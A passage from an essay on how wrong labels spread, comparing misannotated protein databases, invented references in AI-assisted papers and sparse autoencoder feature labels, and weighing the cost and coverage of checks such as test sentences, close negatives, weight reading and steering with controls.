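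Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, added errors to a database at known rates, measured how much this reduced agreement between similar sequences, and used the result to work out how many errors were already there. They estimated that 49% of the annotations made using sequence similarity were wrong, compared with 13–18% of the rest. In the reuse model, four unchecked steps that each introduce errors into 15% of the correct annotations would produce an error rate of about 48%. But the higher rate could also arise in a single step if assigning functions by similarity is less accurate.

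Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, made a more direct count. They took 37 families of enzymes whose functions experiments had firmly established, and used the known sequence patterns and essential amino acids of each family to check 7,255 entries in four databases. The results depended heavily on who had written the notes:

- In Swiss-Prot, where expert curators review every entry, the error rate was close to 0% for most families.
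- In the three databases that relied mainly on software, average error rates for a group of related families mostly lay between 5% and 63%.
- For ten of the 37 families, more than 80% of the entries in at least one database were wrong.

The error rate also rose over time. In one of the automated databases, almost none of the entries deposited in 1993 were wrong, compared with about 40% of those deposited in 2005. Schnoes and colleagues found clusters of errors that looked copied. One protein had the name of the enzyme mandelate racemase, although its sequence fitted a different enzyme, and 11 nearly identical proteins had the same wrong name.

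The rise fits the reuse model with a low catch rate, and Swiss-Prot fits it with a high one. These fits don't prove that errors spread through reuse, because the databases rarely record where a note came from. Later deposits may have been harder to label, which would raise m even if no errors were passed on. Error rates also varied from 0% to 90% between families in the same group, so a model with one value of m cannot predict the rate for a particular family.

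Few of the errors were corrected after publication. Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random 111 of the entries they had found to be wrong. Three had been corrected, one had lost its note, and the other 107 (96%) were unchanged. A main reason is that the database is an archive, where only an entry's submitters can change it. Even Swiss-Prot had one of the wrong names, for a soybean protein whose function a published experiment had already identified.

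### A class of enzymes that kept getting worse

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) studied a class of enzymes listed in the BRENDA database that oxidise acids such as lactate. They chose 122 representative proteins, made them in bacteria and were able to test 65.

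They concluded that at least 78% of the class was mislabelled, because that share lacked the structural unit found in every confirmed member. None of the 41 tested proteins without this unit behaved like a typical member of the class. Some acted only on a different acid, and others were different kinds of enzyme. A few may have been labelled correctly but failed the test because they had folded incorrectly.

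Between the 2017 and 2019 versions of the database, the class grew from 1,058 sequences to 1,659. (One passage in the paper gives the starting size as 601, but that is the difference between the two totals.) The number of sequences with the expected unit fell by 11, so all the growth came from proteins that lacked it and probably don't belong. The estimated error rate rose from 78% to 87%. Rembeza and Engqvist suspect that researchers first misidentified one of these enzymes in the laboratory, and software then gave the same label to its relatives.

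A later test with another tool gave roughly similar results. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* reports that the tool did not assign the expected label to 86% of the 2017 sequences or 90% of the 2019 ones. The absence of a label doesn't show that the expected label is wrong.

The rest of BRENDA looks better, though the check was cruder. About 18% of its sequences have little similarity to any tested member of their class, so their labels are doubtful but not necessarily false. Newer software may not solve the problem by itself. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* checked predictions for more than 450 *E. coli* proteins of unknown function and found that the models mostly failed to predict anything new and made basic logical errors that human annotators avoid.

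Correct information often existed but did not reach the databases. Rembeza and Engqvist studied four mislabelled proteins in detail and, for each one, found published work on a related protein that gave the right function. Only one of those papers had led to a corrected entry. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* describes another group of enzymes in which a mistake from the 1990s persisted for more than 20 years.

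Biologists can also point to wrong conclusions caused by database errors, which is harder to do for feature labels. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) cites studies that misidentified disease-causing organisms or drew false conclusions about evolution because of faulty records. Correcting an error means changing several records at once, often in several databases, and the records seldom show which entries copied the mistake.

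### How far feature labels resemble protein labels

People review only a small share of either protein annotations or feature labels. In 2021, curators had reviewed about 0.3% of the nearly 185 million proteins in UniProt, the largest of these collections. Feature libraries have tens of millions of entries, and few people read more than a handful. People also reuse both kinds of label without the evidence behind them, as when someone downloads Neuronpedia's labels but not the example texts.

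A description can also become more specific when others reuse it. One protein database used the name "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" for a structural unit that many enzymes share. Other databases copied the name without saying that it referred to a shared unit, so a reader would think that one enzyme performs both reactions. Schnoes and colleagues say that no such enzyme exists in that group. Similarly, Lim and colleagues called features with labels about secrecy "deception features".

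Protein annotation software and automated explainers differ mainly in where they get their labels. Protein software takes a new entry's label from an older entry, so one mistake can produce many. An explainer such as Delphi works from the new feature's own activating texts and usually isn't given any other feature's label, so a wrong label on one coffee feature usually doesn't pass to the next. The mistake can still spread to a circuit diagram, a steering experiment or an auditing agent's report that uses the label.

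Errors in old labels can pass into new ones through training data. Li and colleagues trained their models on Neuronpedia's labels, so the models could learn its mistakes, although they avoided at least one, the wrong label for the "rather than" feature. Learning from many labels may average out random mistakes but preserve systematic ones, though nobody appears to have tested this on feature labels.

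The typical mistakes also differ. Schnoes and colleagues found that 85% of the wrong protein labels were too specific for the evidence, usually because software had named one enzyme family when the sequence supported only a broader group. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe Delphi's mistakes as a "vaguely-correct broadness" and their own agent's as overly specific. A broad label is less likely to be false than a specific one, but it allows many interpretations, so a later researcher may read more into it than the texts support.

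Finally, a laboratory can test which reaction an enzyme catalyses, and this gives Schnoes and colleagues a standard for counting errors. Feature labels lack such a standard, which *DECODE* lists as an open problem. If no short phrase describes a feature well, nobody can say exactly when its label became wrong, and a rate of error growth would be hard to define. But feature labels are faster to check on new text, because anyone with the model can run a sentence through it in seconds, while testing an enzyme requires making the protein first.

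### Invented references that enter other papers

The best measurements of AI-written errors in recent research concern citations, which are easy to check because a cited work either exists or does not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. They matched titles against large bibliographic databases and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Because some real references always fail to match, they counted only the increase in the rate of unmatched references since before language models came into wide use.

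They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. By August, the rate was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology) and 1.91% on SSRN (social sciences and law). In most affected papers, only a small proportion of the references were invented. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had higher rates, which supports the explanation that authors accepted language models' suggestions without checking them.

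Zhao and colleagues also estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed moderation, although moderators don't set out to check reference lists. Of those in bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% were still there after publication. In the reuse model, a process that introduces errors into 18% of claims at each step would settle at 40% wrong with arXiv's catch rate of about 21%, and at 51% wrong with the journals' rate of about 15%. Feature labels have their own checks, so these figures only illustrate how little ordinary review can catch.

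Some invented references have already been reused. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that correspond to no real publication but appear as references in other papers. Someone who looks up such a title may take the entry for a real work. Their software had a similar weakness, because it accepted an unmatched title if Google Scholar had consistent evidence that several papers cited it. The more often people copy an invented reference, the more likely it is to pass that check.

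We can't tell from these data how much of the increase comes from copying. Two language models could independently invent the same plausible title, and authors who use these models can add new false references without copying any. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports a study of biomedical papers by Topaz and colleagues in which the share with a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. This tenfold rise could also come entirely from more authors using language models. Zhao and colleagues expect future models to learn these references from their training data, but they did not measure this.

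Citations are probably a poor guide to the size of the problem for labels, since a wrong label is much harder to recognise than a missing paper. A closer comparison is research in which a language model annotates texts and a statistical test then uses the annotations. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that the risk of a wrong conclusion typically exceeded 40% when the annotations had an F1 score below 0.5. Better annotations reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance were especially unreliable. The classifier in *DECODE* scored 0.23 to 0.29 on a related measure, so a study that relied on its verdicts without checking them could easily reach a wrong conclusion, although the 40% figure doesn't transfer directly because the tasks are different.

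### Why the errors might not build up

Researchers can sometimes stop a wrong claim before anyone reuses it by changing a feature and observing the model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studied where GPT-2 small fails at identifying who receives an object in a sentence. One person, in a single pass, interpreted feature 17,491 as detecting cryptographic keys. Switching the feature off ruled out the simplest causal explanation, that this feature alone caused what the paper calls the keys effect. The paper notes that several features or an earlier layer could still explain the effect.

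That experiment tested what the feature causes, so its result doesn't show whether the label is correct. An experiment can also succeed when a label is wrong, as in the example of a "Texas" group that includes a feature for Southern cities. Interventions therefore raise c more for causal claims than for labels, and they raise it for labels only when a wrong label would change the result.

Labels are also easy to rewrite. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so new labels for a circuit of five features would cost about $2 to $8.50. But rewriting a label in the library doesn't correct the papers that used the old one. The archived protein entries show how long a known mistake can last when nobody is responsible for passing on the correction.

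*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents an agent that tests a label before accepting it. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, scores the label on seven measures and revises it, repeating this up to four times. A revised label ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and for 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

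Those figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The original label competed with up to four revised ones, and a random ranking of all five would put a revised label first 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, which supplied most of the sample, a revised label came first for only 64% of features, so the original came first more often than it would in a random ranking of five.

The individual cases are more persuasive. One feature was originally labeled as being about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it responds to informal French. For another feature, neither code and equations nor medical research was clearly the better explanation, so the agent flagged it as having several meanings. An ordinary pipeline would have stored a single label without a warning.

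The same system can also look for features without using stored labels. It runs groups of prompts, such as Spanish prompts and prompts in other languages, through the model and uses statistical tests to find features that are more active on one group. It corrects for the large number of features tested, and a language model then screens the candidates. Wrong labels in a library can't affect this search, though the screening model can still make mistakes. But the step that refines labels may start from an existing label, which could bias it towards the old mistake.

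Later work often starts from new features. Neuronpedia lists several sets of features for GPT-2 small alone, and sets for recent models such as Gemma 4 31B. Each new SAE has its own features, which need new labels, so wrong labels for an older set drop out of use unless someone compares the two sets. But if the same explainer writes the new labels from the same kind of evidence, it can repeat its mistakes. It could easily label a new SAE's feature for tokens ending in "u" as "short substrings" again, without anyone copying the first label.

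## Which checks catch a bad label, and what do they cost?

A person can catch many bad labels in a few minutes by reading a feature's weaker activations and testing a few sentences. Vague labels are harder to catch because they fail only on deliberately difficult texts. A label that misdescribes a feature's effect on the output may pass every test that doesn't measure the output. These checks cost from nothing to $1.70 per feature, the highest cost being for an AI agent that investigates each feature separately.

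The layer 29 feature that Ronge and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B is a good test case. Its label is "references to coffee", but it activates on the letters "coff", including in "coffin".

### Reading the weaker activations

If a feature's strongest examples are all about coffee, the label "coffee" will look right, but the weaker examples may be about something else. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a sensible sample of up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each activation quartile. It also takes the texts for writing labels and the texts for testing them from separate articles, which prevents the kind of leak that Chen found in Delphi.

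Even a good sample can miss a second meaning. Suppose 5% of the feature's activations are on "coffin". Twenty texts drawn at random from the whole range would include at least one "coffin" text 64% of the time, or 18% of the time if the share were 1%.

According to *DECODE*, SAE studies usually inspect about a hundred features by hand. That is very few for a feature library but more than enough for a paper whose argument depends on five or ten features. Reading the examples that activate a feature catches false labels and labels that miss a spelling pattern, but it can't reveal that a feature labeled "coffee" stays inactive on "espresso".

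### Reading the weights

A second check also takes little compute and needs no example texts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use only the weights of the model and the SAE. They multiply the feature's encoder vector by the model's input embeddings, which gives every token a score for how strongly it should switch the feature on. They also multiply the decoder vector by the output matrix, as Neuronpedia does to list the tokens a feature promotes.

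They then test whether the ten highest-scoring tokens belong together. The tokens should have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the feature's effect should be concentrated on a few of them. On the output side, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed all three tests. A language model that judged the token lists without knowing the results mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa of 0.83).

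The pass rate doesn't measure the share of features that are meaningful, because Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median of one layer, which makes half of that layer's features pass each test. If the three tests were independent, 12.5% would pass all of them, and if they were identical, 50% would.

This check suits the coffee feature because it works best near the output in Llama 3.1 8B, where over half of the final layer's features pass. "Coffee" and "coffin" would probably both rank high among the promoted tokens, and a person reading the list would see the problem. The spelling test would not catch it, since it favours any list of similar-looking words.

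Weights provide little information about features that depend on a whole sentence. Some features also act by directing the model's attention. Liu and Deng switched off features that their method had flagged as controlling what a token attends to, and the median effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times that of a comparison feature. A label written from example texts would not describe this role.

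*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also avoids example texts. It inserts a feature's decoder vector into a language model whose later layers are fine-tuned to describe the feature in words. A researcher could compare that description with the library's label, but a mismatch would only be a reason to look more closely. Bad labels explained fewer than half of the disagreements that Li and colleagues examined. In about 27% of them the trained model was wrong, in 11% the judge was wrong, and in 18% the feature's activations were too sparse to predict.

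### Writing sentences to test the label

The next check is to write sentences that fit the label and see whether the feature activates. In July 2024 EleutherAI automated this for 300 labels of GPT-2 features by asking a language model for ten texts per label. For a significant fraction of the labels, the texts did not activate the feature.

*SAEExplainer* gives two examples. Neuronpedia's label for feature 1943 was about web development instructions, but texts written from it produced no activation. The feature responds to code in Dart, a programming language. The label for feature 31936 was "third-person singular verbs", but the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

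Sentences that shouldn't activate the feature are just as important. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent a tool for both kinds, and for two more:

- **Contrastive pairs** are two sentences that differ only in the element the label names.
- **Break tests** are sentences designed to prove the current label wrong.

Three short sentences would be enough to test the coffee feature's label. The feature should activate on "She ordered a coffee" and "They carried the coffin" but not on "She ordered an espresso". The coffin sentence is hard to think of because a person who has read only the label has no reason to try it, and a language model may miss such cases too. For EleutherAI's "stop" feature, a model might write only sentences with "don't" and never try "won't". Reading the feature's weaker activations first would suggest better test sentences.

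Typing sentences into Neuronpedia's test box is free. Paulo and colleagues' detection test costs about 0.6 cents per label. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which does more than test sentences, costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. At the agent's price, checking the 42 features in Patel and colleagues' Dallas graph would cost $16 to $71, and checking the 50 million features and vectors on Neuronpedia would cost $20 million to $85 million.

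### Texts that nearly fit

Changing the texts that don't activate the feature can make an ordinary detection test much harder. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, argue that automated labels tend to be too broad and ignore features with several meanings. They replace random text with close negatives, which are sentences similar to those that activate the feature but that don't activate it themselves.

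Suppose 95 of the coffee feature's 100 activating texts are about coffee and five are about coffins. The scorer accepts the 95 and rejects nearly all random texts, so "references to coffee" scores about (0.95 + 1) / 2, or 97.5%. If the 100 non-activating texts are instead close negatives, and 60 of them are about espresso or lattes, the scorer wrongly accepts those 60 and the score falls to (0.95 + 0.4) / 2, or 67.5%. A label such as "words containing 'coff'" could score close to 100% on both tests.

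Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also replaced the single-phrase label with a structured format that describes a feature in components, and built a tree-based method that refines the description over several rounds. For the coffee feature, one component might be the drink and another the letters in unrelated words. They report that the format and the method both improved explanations, and that close negatives exposed biases in existing methods. A structured label might also help with the problem Parkhamchuk and Payne found, where scorers misapplied careful labels with many qualifications, but that would need to be tested separately.

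Close negatives catch labels that are too broad. They do less to catch labels that are too narrow, which fail on the activating texts instead. They also can't show whether the problem is in the label or the feature. If a feature did represent coffee but a more specific feature had absorbed the espresso texts, the correct label would get the same low score.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* chooses as its difficult texts those on which the labeled feature is inactive but a feature with a similar decoder vector is active. It reports scores on these and on random texts separately. Two language models write the labels, and each tests the labels the other wrote.

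### Telling a feature from its neighbours

A label can survive close negatives and still fit several features, the problem that McCann calls descriptive collision. McCann proposes a discrimination score to detect it:

score = (1/k) × Σ P[ J(t⁺) > J(t⁻) ]

The sum runs over k neighbours, the features most often active on the same texts as the tested feature. Text t⁺ activates the feature but not the neighbour, and t⁻ activates the neighbour but not the feature. J is a judge's estimate, from the label alone, of how likely the feature is to activate on a text. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks t⁺ above t⁻.

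Suppose the coffee feature has eight neighbours, five of them about hot drinks. With four pairs per neighbour, the judge might get all 12 pairs right for the three unrelated neighbours. For the hot-drink neighbours, it might get only 5 of 20 right, because "references to coffee" fits a text about espresso better than one about a coffin. The score would be 17 out of 32, or 0.53, which is close to guessing.

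McCann suggests using eight neighbours with four pairs each, and estimates that this takes about 32 judge calls per feature. Rating the two texts in each pair separately would take 64. Paulo and colleagues' detection test already uses 200 texts per feature, so the extra computation may be modest, although that test's scorer reads several texts at a time. McCann did not run the score with a language model as the judge, and nobody appears to have tried it at scale.

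The formula gives no credit for ties, so vague labels would score far below the 0.5 McCann expects if the judge answers only yes or no. Counting each tie as half a point would fix this.

The choice of neighbours is the more serious issue. McCann picks features that are active on the same texts, but when an SAE splits a concept arbitrarily, the two halves may rarely be active together. The method would then leave out the other half, which is the neighbour that matters. Choosing neighbours with similar decoder vectors should find more of these cases. McCann lists this as an alternative but has not tested how much the choice changes the scores.

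McCann also offers a correction that needs no judge. It divides a label's detection score by the number of features with exactly the same label, so a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns", which 101 features share, would become 0.009. The correction would miss labels that express the same meaning in different words, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by adding a few pointless words to a label.

### Steering against a control

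Detection-style tests don't measure a feature's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found that scoring labels by the effect of an intervention explains some features that other scores miss. This test is useful only with a prompt on which rival labels predict different results. Turning up the coffee feature after "My favorite drink is" would probably produce "coffee" under either label. Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral distinguishes the labels, and in that test the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

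A control shows whether any feature would have had the same effect. Liu and Deng's design is a good example. They switched off 100 features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on the prompt that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit of the token that the weights tied most closely to the feature. For each feature, they also switched off a control feature of matched size that was active at the same position but had failed the token test.

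The chosen feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Its median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. This confirms that the token lists are accurate when the model runs, but it doesn't test any library label.

Researchers who test thousands of features this way will find some large effects by chance. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, compares the model with and without each feature and turns the results into an e-value. If the feature has no effect, the e-value averages at most 1, so a large one is evidence of an effect. To keep the expected share of false findings at or below α among N features, k features can pass if each has an e-value of at least:

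N / (α × k)

With 16,384 features and an α of 5%, a feature would need an e-value of about 328,000 to pass on its own. If 100 features pass, each needs only about 3,300. Researchers can stop collecting data at any point without invalidating the result.

Steering catches labels that are wrong about how a feature affects the model's output. It can't distinguish labels that predict the same change, such as "Texas" and "Southern cities" in the Dallas graph, and it shows little about the range of texts that activate a feature. It takes computing time and requires access to the model's internals.

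### Repeating the analysis without the labels

The last check tests whether the conclusion depends on the labels at all. For label scores, Chen proposes two controls, shuffling the labels between features and finding the best rule that ignores the labels. A score counts as evidence only if it beats that rule and shuffling removes the advantage.

On ordinary stretches of text, a commercial scorer called Jev predicted activations with a correlation of 0.331 using the real labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones. The correlations for an open model with 8 billion parameters were 0.194 and 0.019, so both scorers were using the labels. On Neuronpedia's stored snippets, by contrast, Chen trained a small scorer without labels, and it reached 83% of the score of the same design trained with labels.

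To check a claim about a model, a second researcher can repeat the feature selection or grouping with index numbers in place of labels, reading only the texts and the effects. If they reach the same conclusion, a wrong label probably didn't cause it. For a hand-annotated attribution graph, this takes another one to two hours of expert time, and it doesn't identify which label is wrong.

Some studies avoid the problem by not basing their results on feature labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, gets its results from probes and uses a few labels only to help readers interpret the tables.

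The table puts the checks in rough order of cost.

| Check | Known cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read strong and weak activations | A few minutes of a person's time | False labels, missed spelling patterns | Texts on which the feature wrongly stays inactive |
| Read the weights | Little computing, no language model | Tokens the feature directly promotes or responds to | Meanings that depend on context, attention roles |
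| Write test sentences | Free by hand; $0.39 to $1.70 per feature for an agent with further tools | Broad labels, inactivity on fitting text | Meanings the writer doesn't think of |
| Close negatives | Perhaps about a cent per feature, as for ordinary detection | Broad labels | Narrow labels, effects on the output |
| Discrimination score | About 32 judge calls per feature | Labels that fit several features | Neighbours left out of the comparison, effects on the output |
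| Steer with a control | Computing time; no published price | Wrong claims about effects | Labels that predict the same effect |
| Repeat without labels | A second run of the analysis | Conclusions that depend on a wrong label | Which label is wrong |

### What a paper should record

Other researchers can run these checks only if they can find the same feature and know which label the paper used. *Beyond the Black Box* identifies each feature by the model, the source of the SAE and the feature's index. It also lists the evidence behind each label and uses Neuronpedia's descriptions as a cross-check, not as ground truth. But its own check compares labels with the strongest activations, which for the coffee feature might all be about coffee.

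A Neuronpedia page contains much of the information a paper needs to copy. For example, one page for feature 25564 in layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B gives the label "negations and their contexts in sentences", the labelling method, and the explainer, GPT-4o mini. It also shows that a bot requested the label. The example texts come from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total, so a feature that activates once in a million tokens would have about three examples.

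For each feature that matters to its argument, a paper should record:

- the model, the layer, the SAE and the feature's index;
- the exact label, who or what wrote it, and the date the researchers read it, since libraries replace labels;
- whether a person read the activations, how many, and whether they included weak ones;
- any test sentences, steering strengths and controls, including those that gave unwelcome results.

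This would take one table row per feature. Someone who later found the coffin example could then look up which papers had used the coffee label, and whether anyone had checked any examples besides the strongest ones.
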